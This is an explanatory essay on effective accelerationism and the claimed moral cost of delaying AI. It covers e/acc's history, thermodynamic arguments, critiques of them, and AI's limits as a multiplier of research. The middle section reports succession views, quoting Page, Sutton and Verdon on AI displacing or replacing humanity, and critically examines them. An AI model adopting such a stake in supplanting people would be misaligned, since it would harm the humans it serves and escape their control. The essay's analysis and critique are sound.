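# Effective accelerationism and the moral cost of delaying AI

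## What effective accelerationism is and where it came from

Effective accelerationism, usually written e/acc and pronounced "ee-ack", is a movement that wants technological progress, above all in artificial intelligence (AI), to go as fast as possible. It began on Twitter in 2022 among a few pseudonymous technologists, and by the end of 2023 some of the best-known investors in Silicon Valley supported it. Its adherents oppose most regulation of AI, partly for moral reasons. If AI could find a treatment for a fatal disease in 2030 but the treatment arrives in 2032, some patients it would have saved die in between. Adherents of e/acc count those deaths against whatever caused the delay, whether a law or a company's decision to hold a model back. Such losses are called the cost of delay, meaning the benefits people lose because a technology arrives later than it could have.

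These losses are easy to overlook because the death of a patient before a good drug existed looks like any other death from the disease, whereas a patient injured by a bad drug can be identified and may sue.

### From a newsletter to a manifesto

The earliest known reference to the movement is a May 2022 newsletter by four authors with the Twitter names @BasedBeffJezos, @bayeslord, @zestular and @creatine_cycle. Beff Jezos, whose name plays on Jeff Bezos's, announced e/acc in a tweet the same month and later admitted that the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost", according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. On July 10, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of short claims that runs from the origin of life through capitalism to the settlement of space.

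In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, gave e/acc something to oppose when it published an open letter asking laboratories to pause work on the most powerful AI for at least six months. Prominent AI researchers signed the letter. The New Atlantis attributes much of e/acc's appeal to the dismay of technologists who saw their colleagues turn against a new technology before it had done demonstrable harm.

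On October 16, 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called for "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development" in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He listed Jezos, bayeslord and Nick Land, the philosopher who did most to spread the older accelerationism, among his "patron saints". Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) answered listeners' questions about the manifesto in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, and their investment firm reissued the recording on January 1, 2026.

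In December 2023 Forbes revealed that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) adds that he had co-founded Extropic, a startup that designs chips for running AI, with about $14 million in seed funding. Verdon and Andreessen both stand to earn money if AI grows quickly, which is a reason to check their arguments carefully but doesn't show that the arguments are wrong.

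Verdon now describes Jezos as a character he played. In an interview that the physicist Steve Hsu released on the podcast *Manifold* in July 2026, Verdon explained that Twitter's algorithm rewarded both violent agreement and violent disagreement, so he took the position furthest from the prevailing worry about AI. He hoped to pull opinion, and then policy, back the other way. So not every e/acc slogan reflects a considered belief. Some of what he says under his own name is milder. He used to want "pure decentralization" but now thinks a balance with central authority is right, and he allows that AI may need some regulation one day, though he wants none yet. He has kept the motto "accelerate or die", meaning that people and countries that do not speed up will lose out to those that do.

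Critics and adherents agree that these ideas have spread widely. In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, Maréchal (2026) objects that SpaceX's pitch to investors relied on the promise of an AI that could solve all of humanity's problems, a promise that makes building it as fast as possible "a moral imperative". In the Hsu interview, Verdon praised Elon Musk's pitch for the same company as "straight up e/acc gospel".

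### The quarrel with effective altruism

The word "effective" in the name is a jab at effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money or effort does the most good. Verdon objects to what he takes to be its theory of value, hedonic utilitarianism, the view that people should maximize pleasure and minimize suffering. He told Hsu that this goal leads to slot machines, TikTok and drugs. He considers pain only a noisy signal that an organism may not survive, so he thinks a better theory would measure survival directly. He added that he did not know whether all effective altruists were hedonists. Not all of them are, because effective altruists share the question of how to do the most good but disagree about what the good is.

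The practical disagreement is about AI. Many effective altruists fear that an AI with the wrong goals could kill everyone, and they want AI companies to move carefully. Verdon's reply relies on "hyperstition", Land's word for an idea that helps to make itself true. He argues that people who dwell on catastrophe end up exploring the designs closest to it, much as a laboratory that studies dangerous viruses may leak one. His argument includes no estimate of how large the danger would be if nobody worried. The founders do not dismiss safety work altogether. The New Atlantis quotes bayeslord calling "reliability engineering" valuable while hoping that "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry" lose.

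Despite their hostility, effective altruists and accelerationists share a habit of adding up consequences for people they will never meet. An effective altruist may compare charities by deaths averted per dollar, and an accelerationist may count deaths per year of AI delay. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* treats both philosophies as superficial justifications for what Silicon Valley wanted to do anyway.

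### What it took from Nick Land

Accelerationism is older and much darker. Land, who taught philosophy at the University of Warwick until 1998 and later moved to the anti-democratic right, traces the idea to the French writers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. In 1972 they suggested that the revolutionary course might be to "accelerate the process" of the market instead of withdrawing from it. Some of their followers hoped acceleration would take society beyond capitalism. Land thinks this hope is confused because he sees capital and acceleration as the same thing.

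In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, Land uses control engineering to explain the process. A thermostat uses negative feedback to return a room to its set temperature whenever it drifts. Land argues that modern capitalism runs on positive feedback instead. Commerce and industry stimulate each other, and the loop grows more independent of human control as it speeds up. He attaches no purpose to the process, which he says "grows in order to grow", and he calls mankind "its temporary host, not its master".

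The founders of e/acc kept Land's account of how capitalism works but dropped his nihilism. The *Notes* describe capitalism as a form of intelligence that finds energy and other useful things in the environment and directs them to the growth of civilization, and a footnote credits Land with this view. Verdon still calls himself "Landian" in this sense. The founders hold that the process is good and that people ought to help it along. Andreessen borrows Land's phrase "techno-capital machine" but insists that the machine "works for us", which is nearly the opposite of Land's description of mankind as a temporary host.

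Veterans of the earlier movement noticed the change. Garry Tan, who runs the startup accelerator Y Combinator, protested online that e/acc was nonpartisan and cared about "creating as much human abundance as possible". In *Effective Accelerationism*, the blogger XG (2023) found this very entertaining because Tan had openly admitted what XG's circle had suspected from the start, that e/acc was "a centrist accelerationism".

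### Two reasons for speed

Land gives no reason to welcome acceleration, so his successors came up with two largely unrelated reasons of their own, one cosmic and one humanitarian.

The cosmic justification is that growth in intelligence and energy use is good in itself. The *Notes* present this growth as the "will of the universe", based on a thermodynamic argument about why life arises. Verdon measures this growth on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by how much energy they capture. He reasons that a civilization's intelligence is its total power multiplied by the intelligence it gets from each watt, and in the Hsu interview he called more of that intelligence "the ultimate good". The *Notes* profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that a mind in silicon would be as good as one in a brain.

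The humanitarian justification is that faster discovery saves and improves lives, and Andreessen states it most plainly. He regards AI as a "universal problem solver". He writes that medicine is in the stone age compared with what people and machines could achieve together, and that AI can fix common causes of death from car crashes to pandemics. He concludes that slowing AI would cause deaths, which he calls a form of murder. A treatment that arrives in 2032 instead of 2030 would be an example of such a harmful delay. The argument also relies on a factual premise, the discovery multiplier, which is the claim that AI raises the output of research in every field, not only in computing.

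Adherents move between the two justifications. A contributor to an online forum for effective altruists reports, in *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, that adherents see AI safety advocates as standing in the way of "longevity, prosperity, and galactic colonization", a list that combines benefits to people with a goal for the universe. The difference often has no practical effect, since the same AI might design both a drug and a fusion reactor.

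The choice between the humanitarian and cosmic measures sometimes matters a great deal. A humanitarian would immediately want a drug that gives people in their eighties five more good years, but the drug would barely register on the Kardashev scale, which measures how much energy a civilization uses. If machines replaced humanity and went on to surround the sun with power stations, that would be a triumph by the cosmic measure and the worst thing that has ever happened by the humanitarian one.

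When Hsu raised the wish that humans not disappear, Verdon answered that the world needs a morality indifferent to what minds are made of. He hopes for a symbiosis of people and machines, but he also said he was at peace with every path, including one in which some machines separate from humans entirely. He is a little unenthusiastic about the prospect of longer lives, which draws many people to the humanitarian argument. He said he favors them, but that if immortality were best in evolutionary terms, "we would be immortal" already.

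Mother Jones describes e/acc as the belief that faster profit-driven innovation is both morally good and inevitable. This raises another problem, because nobody can delay what is inevitable. Verdon answers that progress will happen somewhere, whatever any one country does, so the remaining choice is who gets left behind and how much needless suffering occurs on the way. On this view, delay can still hurt people, but what is at stake is the value of having AI sooner rather than the whole value of AI.

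### The terms of the accounting

Verdon speaks of the "opportunity cost" of stopping AI, which is economists' term for the value of the best alternative that a choice rules out. If a regulator holds a model back for two years of tests, the opportunity cost includes any discoveries that people would have made with it in that time. Skipping the tests has an opportunity cost too, namely the accidents they would have prevented. Verdon told Hsu that nobody can even estimate the reward that a halt would forgo. Without an estimate, the reward can't be weighed against anything else, even though the claim sounds like a reason to press on.

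Suppose the disease in the opening example kills 100,000 people a year. A two-year wait for the treatment means up to 200,000 more deaths, and fewer if the treatment fails some patients or reaches them slowly. Health economists would also measure how much life each person lost, in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), which are years of life weighted by the person's health or quality of life. A year in full health counts as 1, and a year with a serious illness might count as 0.6. If each victim would otherwise have lived ten more years at a weight of 0.8, the wait causes a loss of 200,000 × 10 × 0.8, or 1.6 million QALYs. The loss would be several times as large if the same number of children died.

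The timing of benefits also matters if the accountant uses a discount rate, which is the yearly percentage by which later benefits count for less than earlier ones. At a rate *r*, a benefit that arrives in *t* years counts for 1/(1 + *r*)^*t* of its full value. At 3 percent, a QALY ten years from now counts for about 0.74 of a QALY today, and a QALY a century from now for about 0.05. With a high rate, delay greatly reduces a benefit's value and the distant future counts for little, so the choice of rate partly determines the answer.

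The largest disagreements come from the question of whose lives to count. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only through its effects on particular people, and in arguments about AI these are usually the people alive now. On an impersonal view, future people count as well, even if present choices decide whether they will exist. On both views, today's patients have a reason to want the treatment in 2030. The views differ on existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody could overthrow. If only the living count, extinction is as bad as the deaths of roughly eight billion people. An impersonal view adds everyone who would have lived afterward, which makes a two-year wait for a cure look very small in comparison. Some humanitarian arguments for speed also include future people.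 Andreessen, for example, looks forward to a population of 50 billion or more, most of whom do not exist yet.

Much of the dispute is about superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Optimists expect it to produce the greatest cures, and those who fear it expect it to cause catastrophe. Verdon fears a different catastrophe. He told Hsu that he dreads a world government that takes over the leading laboratories in the name of safety and then manages the population with a single, unrivaled AI, and that he would rather die than see it. Like the people he calls doomers, he is weighing a lasting disaster against other goods, and he disagrees with them partly about which policy would cause one.

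None of these terms is exclusive to e/acc, and many people who consider the moral cost of delay reject the label. Someone can believe, for example, that slow drug approval kills people without having any opinion on the will of the universe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, has written about the cost of delay, as have Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI startup Mechanize, and the journalist Kelsey Piper. None of the three is a member of the movement. The New Atlantis also treats "progress studies" as a separate current. It grew out of a 2019 article by the economist Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and its followers work on removing institutional obstacles to things like clean energy, housing and scientific research.

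## Whether physics can make growth good

The cosmic justification for speed starts from a theory about how life began. In the *Notes*, Beff Jezos and bayeslord move from that theory to advice on regulating AI in a few dozen bullet points. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When energy flows through matter, the matter tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more of that energy. The physicist Jeremy England calls this dissipative adaptation.
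2. The universe therefore "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy, meaning energy that can do work, and converts it to entropy, which is roughly a measure of how far energy has spread out beyond use.
3. Intelligence and capitalism are faster versions of the same process, because both find resources and use them for growth.
4. By a theorem of the statistician Ronald Fisher, a population gains fitness in proportion to how much its members differ in fitness. A society that wants to adapt should therefore keep variety high and central control low.
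5. People should follow the "will of the universe" and help civilization grow faster.

### What England's work shows

England built on an equation that physicists already had. Imagine filming some molecules as they move around in a warm liquid, and then playing the film backward. The laws of motion allow both versions, but one may be far more likely than the other. In the notation of *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022), the ratio of their probabilities is

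π[γ] / π\*[γ\*] = exp(ΔQ / kT)

Here γ is the path the molecules take and γ\* is the same path in reverse. ΔQ is the heat they release into their surroundings along γ, T is the temperature, and k is a constant that converts temperature into energy. A change that releases a lot of heat is very unlikely to reverse. If the molecules release heat equal to 10 kT, the forward path is about 22,000 times as likely as its reversal.

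England applied this to matter continually driven by an outside energy source, such as light or an oscillating field. Suppose the particles must cross an energy barrier to reach a new arrangement. Particles that absorb energy well from that source cross more often, and once they have released the energy as heat, they rarely cross back. Over time, the matter can come to look designed for its surroundings. In *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014), England's group predicted that this would happen whether or not anything in the system could copy itself.

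The argument first goes wrong with the words "exponentially favors", because the exponential in the equation compares a path with its own reversal, not with other futures. A path that absorbs more work is more likely than the same path backward, but as *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* points out, a completely different route from the same starting point may be even more likely. A boulder that rolls down the north side of a hill will almost never roll back up, but this doesn't show whether boulders on that hill usually roll north or south.

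The stronger tendency does sometimes appear. Kachman, Owen and England simulated a toy chemistry under a rhythmic push and found that the particles formed structures that resonated with the push and absorbed more energy from it. This is evidence about one simple system, and the general idea remains somewhat controversial. England's later work shifted the emphasis from how much energy a system captures to how erratic its motion is. In 2021 he, Pavel Chvykov and colleagues reported experiments in which small jointed robots settled into the patterns of movement with the least random jostling.

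The link to life is looser than the *Notes* suggest. England did calculate the heat that a self-replicating RNA molecule gives off, and *Stochastic energetics and thermodynamics at small scales* (2019) adds that he found by similar reasoning that DNA is far more stable against self-replication. But this heat is a by-product of copying, like the heat a car gives off when it moves, and doesn't measure how good the result is. Jezos and bayeslord define dissipative adaptation as matter extracting "energy and utility" from its environment, but nothing in England's equation stands for utility, so the value they find in the physics comes from their own definition.

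In an afternoon, a forest fire can release energy that the trees took a century to store. If the standard were converting free energy to entropy as fast as possible, the fire would be better than the forest. Adherents of e/acc want complex things that last and spread, not fires, but that preference doesn't come from the equation.

The step to intelligence and capitalism is an analogy rather than a derivation. The analogy has some basis, since brains find food and companies find customers. But plants and microbes, which have no brains, capture nearly all the sunlight that life uses. Markets can also reward capturing resources in ways that harm civilization. A factory that saves money by dumping waste in a river may grow faster while making everyone downstream worse off.

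### A direction without a speed

Even a correct version of the physics would not imply that anyone should hurry. The second law of thermodynamics states that the total entropy of an isolated system does not decrease. This limits the direction of change but does not determine its speed. Paper and air would have more entropy as ash and smoke, but a book can sit on a shelf for centuries because it needs a spark to start burning. Chemists therefore calculate which way a reaction can go separately from how long it will take, which depends on the energy barriers.

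A law that delays an AI model by two years is a barrier of this kind. Like a fireproof cabinet, it doesn't violate thermodynamics. Whether the delay is a good idea depends on what people gain and lose by it, which entropy doesn't measure.

Thermodynamics could even support an argument for patience. Driving a process faster usually wastes more energy as heat, so a civilization that wanted to last as long as possible might spend its free energy slowly. Jezos and bayeslord want to maintain "the very special state of matter that is life and intelligence itself", and they reason that this requires leaving the solar system because most free energy lies outside it. That is a decent argument for leaving eventually, but it does not show that arriving a decade sooner is worth any particular risk.

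### What Fisher proved

Fisher's theorem is true but narrower than the version in the *Notes*. In modern terms, natural selection changes how common different genes are, and this raises a population's average fitness at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness. Fitness means success in leaving offspring, and variance measures how widely individuals differ from the average. The theorem covers only the change that comes from selection. Average fitness can still fall if the climate worsens or a new predator arrives, even while selection is pushing it up.

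Suppose half the cells in a dish leave one descendant each and the other half leave three. Average fitness is 2 and the variance is 1. In the next generation three-quarters of the cells belong to the faster type, so the average rises to 2.5, and over the next two generations it rises to 2.8 and then about 2.93. When generations don't overlap, as here, each gain equals the variance divided by the average, and the gains shrink because selection reduces the variance. So Jezos and bayeslord are right that a population without variety cannot adapt through selection.

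Applying this to economic policy is much harder. The theorem's conditions don't hold for companies, which copy their rivals, merge and change their plans instead of passing on genes. Fitness is also not the same as welfare. A flu strain that spreads faster is fitter, and an app that keeps teenagers awake until three in the morning is fitter in the market's sense. Selection also depends on failures that leave other members of the population alive. That is tolerable when a thousand startups compete and most go bankrupt, but an experiment that harmed everybody at once would leave no unharmed population to carry on.

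The *Notes* contain a better argument against central control that doesn't depend on Fisher. Regulators work from simple models of a complicated society, information degrades as it moves up a hierarchy, and a mistake at the top spreads to everyone below. In a related argument, Friedrich Hayek wrote in 1945 that no planner could gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people. These are strong reasons to distrust a government that wants to plan all AI development.

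They are weaker reasons to reject a particular rule. A limit on lead in paint removes one kind of variety and leaves manufacturers free to compete on everything else, while antitrust law can add variety by breaking up a monopoly. The argument from complexity also undermines its own conclusion, because if society is too chaotic for a regulator to predict, an accelerationist can't predict that it will turn out well without regulation either. Jezos and bayeslord rely instead on "faith in the dynamical adaptation process".

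### From "is" to "ought"

Even if all the science were right, the conclusion would not follow, for a reason David Hume gave in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume noticed that writers on morals would describe how things are and then switch, without explanation, to how they ought to be. An argument that ends with an "ought" needs a premise about what is good or right, and "the universe tends toward X" is not such a premise.

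A reader who commented on the *Notes* made the point with a story about a doctor. The doctor could treat a woman's cancer but declines, because it is the "will of the universe" that she should die and make way for younger living things. He then explains to her how nitrogen from a decaying body returns to the soil. His biology may be correct, but it gives no reason to let her die. In 1893, the biologist T. H. Huxley gave much the same answer to an earlier generation of evolutionary moralists, telling them that ethical progress depended on "combating" the cosmic process rather than imitating it.

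The appeal to physics also faces a dilemma. If physics makes a future of ever greater energy use inevitable, nobody has to help it along, and nobody can do wrong by delaying it. If that future is not inevitable, people have a choice, and nothing in physics obliges them to choose either way. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, includes both ideas in a summary of e/acc. Superhuman AI is "a thermodynamic inevitability", yet people may either speed up the creation of a successor species or try to "freeze technology in amber" and bring about collapse.

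An adherent can reply that physics makes some outcomes more likely without making them certain. The *Notes* refer to a "thermodynamic bias", which leaves room for human effort to matter. This answers the charge that the movement's efforts are pointless, but people often have good reasons to work against the odds. Every human body tends toward decay, for example, and medicine exists to resist that tendency. People who make the humanitarian argument for AI hope it will help us resist decay further, through cures and longer lives.

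The most useful reply treats the physics as a forecast that societies that grow and capture energy will outlast those that don't. On this reading the universe has no goals, but anyone who wants their values to survive should hold values that favor growth. This is consistent with Hume's point, because the "ought" comes from the person's own wish for their values to survive. History also offers some support, since industrial countries conquered or dominated many that industrialized late.

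But the forecast is not a law. Bacteria have survived for billions of years without building anything, and fast-growing empires have collapsed. The advice also depends on what someone hopes will survive. A parent who wants their grandchildren to be alive in 2100 gains nothing from learning that machines with no interest in those grandchildren will capture energy well. And a society that has to give up everything it cares about to compete does not preserve its values, even if it keeps producing energy.

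Some philosophers reject Hume's gap. Philippa Foot argued in *Natural Goodness* (2001) that facts about a species' way of life settle what is good for its members. For example, an oak needs deep roots, and a wolf needs to hunt with its pack. If Foot is right, facts about human beings can support conclusions about good human lives, but those facts would be a strange basis for a standard that a universe without humans could meet.

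Finally, an adherent can assume that intelligence is good. *Unpicking Extinction*, an online essay about attitudes to human extinction, interprets the *Notes* this way. On this reading, e/acc treats the amount of intelligence in the cosmos as good in itself, has no bias toward humans, and accepts whatever that intelligence goes on to do. Assuming a value is legitimate, since nobody has derived the value of human life from physics either. But thermodynamics then plays a much smaller part in the argument. People can use physics to work out how to get more intelligence, but they still have to weigh the value of having more against everything else they care about.

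### A future without people

That competition is hardest for e/acc when its cosmic and humanitarian goals conflict. People now use about 20 terawatts of power. In one possible future, ten billion healthy people could use 40 terawatts, while in another, machines could use 40,000 terawatts with nobody alive. If both futures get the same intelligence from each watt, the one without people scores a thousand times higher on the cosmic measure. But if the measure is quality-adjusted life-years, with each person's year weighted at 0.9, the future with people produces nine billion every year and the other produces none.

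Jezos and bayeslord expect later generations to view loyalty to the human form much as people now view geocentrism, the belief that the sun goes around the earth. But geocentrism was a mistake about where things are, and a person can want humanity to survive without being mistaken about any fact. The *Notes* also observe that humans would never have evolved if earlier species had feared their own evolutionary offshoots. That is true, but evolution usually works through descendants who differ slightly from their parents, which is different from someone building a replacement for you and killing you.

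The claim that a mind in silicon could matter as much as a mind in a brain is easy to confuse with the claim that it would therefore be fine for silicon minds to replace people. Anyone can accept the first and reject the second, just as someone can believe that all nations are equal without believing that one may wipe out another and take its land.

The machines might also feel nothing. The *Notes* dismiss this worry by claiming that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would be at a thermodynamic disadvantage, but give no evidence for it. Their own account of capitalism suggests otherwise. It treats companies as "meta-organisms" that are very good at capturing resources, and a company presumably has no feelings beyond those of the people in it. If machines can also capture resources well without feeling anything, the energy measure would give its highest score to a universe in which nobody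 enjoys anything.

Some prominent technologists have welcomed succession without belonging to e/acc. According to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), the Google co-founder Larry Page regards superintelligence as "just the next step in evolution" and has reportedly called efforts to protect humanity from it "speciesist". The article also quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI by reward), as saying in 2023 that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession".

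The most prominent recent attack on such views is *Suicidal Compassion*, published on September 9, 2026, by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. It warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to get it. Accelerationists are a lesser target. The distinction matters because utilitarians who favor replacing humans with AIs at least need those AIs to be happy, while someone who values only intelligence and energy does not.

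Effective altruists answered in a forum thread, *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*. Its original poster called the essay excellent and well informed, but a commenter objected that effective altruists worry about extinction "almost obsessively". The commenter added that utilitarians have good reasons to keep humans in control, because AIs may be incapable of wellbeing or may suffer. The commenter also said that Hendrycks assumes impartiality must be wrong because its conclusions are unwelcome, and that slave owners would have found its conclusions unwelcome too.

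Another participant argued that wanting happy successors is not a reason to build superintelligence soon. A superintelligence with the wrong goals wouldn't pursue anyone's wellbeing, including that of AIs, so even a successionist must first learn how to give it the right goals. Someone else doubted this, because an AI told to maximize its own wellbeing might do so very well and wipe out humanity in the process. Both outcomes would be bad for the people alive at the time, and a superintelligence with the wrong goals would also be bad for the successionist.

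Three months before the essay, Hendrycks proposed an alternative to impartiality in *Eigenism* (2026). Under this proposal, an agent should judge an outcome by adding up *c* × *w* for everyone in it, where *w* is a being's wellbeing and *c* is how closely it is connected to the agent's own "pattern" of information. These weights make succession harder to justify but don't rule it out. In a simplified case, a person has a connection of 0.9 to humanity and 0.1 to a machine society. If humanity's total wellbeing is 10 and the machines' is 50, the person should favor humanity, by 9 to 5. If the machines' wellbeing is 100, the person should favor the machines, by 10 to 9.

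The blog post *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, which predates the September essay, raises deeper problems with the theory. Hendrycks's illustrative estimates imply that a person matters to themselves about 360 billion times as much as a foreign stranger does. The theory also gives less weight to each copy of a being as the copies multiply, so it implies that killing everyone on Earth would not be bad if an identical Earth existed elsewhere. It would also favor replacing humanity with people more like oneself. These objections damage the theory, but the warning still holds because people alive now have a claim not to be killed, which is enough to condemn a violent succession without any formula for similarity.

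### Cowen's sturdier case for growth

Growth can be very valuable without being the purpose of the universe. In *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), the economist Tyler Cowen defends growth because people in richer societies tend to have longer lives, better medicine, more comfort and more freedom to choose how to live. His measure of growth, "Wealth Plus", adds leisure, unpaid work at home and the benefits of a healthy environment to the usual economic statistics.

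Much of Cowen's case rests on compounding. An economy that grows by 1 percent a year is 2.7 times as large after a century, and one that grows by 2 percent is 7.2 times as large. Cowen calculates that if American growth had been one percentage point lower each year from 1870 to 1990, the United States would have been no richer in 1990 than Mexico was. He refuses to discount the wellbeing of later generations just because they come later, so a small change in the growth rate can outweigh most other things a government does.

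Cowen limits the pursuit of growth in ways that the *Notes* do not. He says growth has to be sustainable, and that policy should protect the stability of civilization alongside the growth rate. He also holds that basic human rights constrain the pursuit of growth, so a government could not kill a minority to raise national income, however large the compounded gain. The 40,000-terawatt future without people would fail all these tests, since it has no human welfare and might have begun with the largest violation of rights in history.

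Cowen's argument also has weak points. Growth doesn't help everyone automatically, and the historical link between national income and human welfare arose in economies that needed human workers. If AI did most of the work, output could rise sharply while people who owned no share of the machines gained little, unless governments or owners passed the gains on. Still, researchers can check whether growth is helping people by looking at wages, health and life expectancy, and they have no such test for claims about the will of the universe.

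Rights also complicate using Cowen's argument to argue for speeding up AI. Building a very powerful system may expose billions of people to a danger they never agreed to. A right against all such exposure would forbid far too much, including driving, which puts pedestrians at some risk. Most people accept that risk because it is small and they benefit from roads. Whether a right rules out speeding up AI therefore depends on how large the danger is and who shares in the benefits.

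## How AI is supposed to multiply discovery, and what limits it

The humanitarian case for developing AI quickly depends on the claim that AI could speed up research in many fields at once, so it matters how AI would do this.

Most inventions, such as a quieter dishwasher, improve a single product, but a few improve the search for other inventions. Economists call these methods of invention. The microscope was one. Another was the technique of crossing inbred lines to make hybrid corn, which the economist Zvi Griliches studied in the 1950s. Breeders could use it to develop a separate high-yielding variety for each region.

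Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2018), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, suggested that AI may be a general-purpose "method of invention", useful for searching in many fields. They distinguished this from automation. A welding robot makes cars cheaper, but software that predicts how molecules behave could help people look for drugs, batteries and fertilizers. They also expected companies to race to control the large datasets used to train such software, and they recommended that researchers share the most important ones.

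### The equation for ideas

Economists who study long-run growth often describe the production of ideas with one equation:

dA/dt = θ S^λ A^φ

A is the stock of ideas, and dA/dt is the rate at which new ones arrive. S is research effort, which economists usually measure by the number of researchers or the money spent on them. θ (theta) is a scale factor that reflects how good the researchers' tools and methods are.

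The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas. If λ is 0.5, they find only about 1.4 times as many, because some of them are running the same experiments. The exponent φ (phi) measures the effect of past discoveries on new ones. It is positive if old ideas help people find new ones, as calculus helped physicists, and negative if people have already found the easy ideas. When φ is −1, doubling the stock of ideas halves the rate at which the same researchers find more.

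AI could affect several terms in the equation. A program that does a scientist's job adds to S, and its owner can run thousands of copies. A tool that makes human scientists more productive raises θ. Software that reads the whole literature might raise λ by reducing duplication, or φ by reminding people of forgotten results. If AI multiplied research effort by ten and nothing else changed, ideas would arrive ten times as fast with λ at 1, but only about 3.2 times as fast with λ at 0.5.

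Forecasts of explosive progress add a loop in which AI does the research that produces better AI. If research effort (S) then grows in proportion to the stock of ideas (A), the rate of discovery depends on A^(λ+φ). The percentage growth rate keeps rising if λ + φ is more than 1, but falls if it is less than 1, even though the researchers keep improving.

The best-known measurements of research productivity are discouraging. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared economic growth with the research effort behind it. American research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while growth per unit of effort had fallen 41-fold. They found the same pattern in particular industries. For example, doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They calculated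 that research effort across the whole economy has to double every 13 years to keep growth steady.

Accelerationists say this decline makes a multiplier necessary. A country with a shrinking population can't keep doubling its number of scientists, but it can build more computers. Andreessen makes a version of this argument in his manifesto, where he observes that rich societies are losing population and concludes that only technology can sustain growth indefinitely.

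By the same numbers, multiplying research effort would achieve a great deal, but it would not bring endless abundance. A tenfold increase is a little over three doublings, so by the 13-year rule it would keep growth at its present rate for about 43 years.

The equation also treats all research effort as interchangeable. But biologists need cells, mice and lab benches, and ten times as many AI biologists would not learn ten times as much from the same lab. Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, told the Center for Humane Technology that biomedicine already has too few resources to run experiments for all its scientists. She said that, by some estimates, the doubling time of medical knowledge has fallen from 50 years in the 1950s to 73 days, yet approvals of new treatments have stayed flat. The 73-day figure is hard to believe, since it would mean a 32-fold increase every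 year. Her point doesn't depend on it, because Bloom and his co-authors also found that much more research was producing less progress.

### Amodei's compressed century

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an influential essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, forecasts that AI will multiply discovery but also considers these limits. Amodei asked how much extra intelligence helps when other things are in short supply. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains nothing by hiring pilots. He wrote that science could be limited in a similar way by the time cells and animals take to grow, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, legal restrictions, public reluctance and the laws of physics.

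Amodei still expected the returns to be high in biology. He argued that a few discoveries, such as gene editing and mRNA vaccines, account for much of the field's progress, and that small groups of talented people often made them years after they became possible. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial DNA sequences behind CRISPR, but took about 25 years to turn them into a tool for editing genes. If biology was mainly short of insight, millions of AI scientists working together could supply more. They could also invent better instruments and get around some of the other limits.

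He estimated that such a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would speed up biology at least tenfold and fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He thought it might cut deaths from cancer by 95 percent. He doubted that the speed-up would reach a hundredfold, because experiments and clinical trials take time. But he also argued that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work. This is statistically plausible, since a trial of a drug with twice the effect needs only about a quarter as many patients to show that the effect is real.

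It is too early to call the forecast wrong, because the 5 to 10 years begin when the AI he described arrives, which he thought could happen as early as 2026. AI now proves unsolved mathematical theorems, which was one of his criteria. Nobody has shown that it meets another, outperforming Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields, including biology. If the period began this year, it would end between 2031 and 2036.

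Amodei offered the tenfold figure as a judgment. In his CRISPR example, extra intelligence might have brought the insight forward by decades, but turning it into an approved treatment took another 11 years. Scientists published the gene-editing method in 2012, and a regulator first approved a treatment based on it in late 2023.

### Faster discovery and slow trials

A bottleneck is a step that limits the speed of the whole process however fast the other steps become. Suppose a drug takes five years to discover and seven to test and approve. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, that step shrinks to six months, but the total wait only falls from 12 years to 7.5, which makes the whole process 1.6 times as fast. Even if AI discovered the drug instantly, the process would be only about 1.7 times as fast.

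| What changes | Discovery (years) | Testing and approval (years) | Total (years) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 7 | 12 | 1.0 |
| Discovery ten times faster | 0.5 | 7 | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| Testing twice as fast | 5 | 3.5 | 8.5 | 1.4 |
| Both | 0.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 3.0 |

Speeding up both discovery and testing helps much more than speeding up either alone. Once discovery takes only six months, testing takes up almost all the remaining time.

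But AI could increase the number of drugs that arrive each year without shortening the wait for any one of them. If AI let companies start testing ten times as many good candidates, and each still took seven years to test, ten times as many cures could come out after seven years. For patients with a disease that nobody is working on now, that increase could matter more than a shorter wait.

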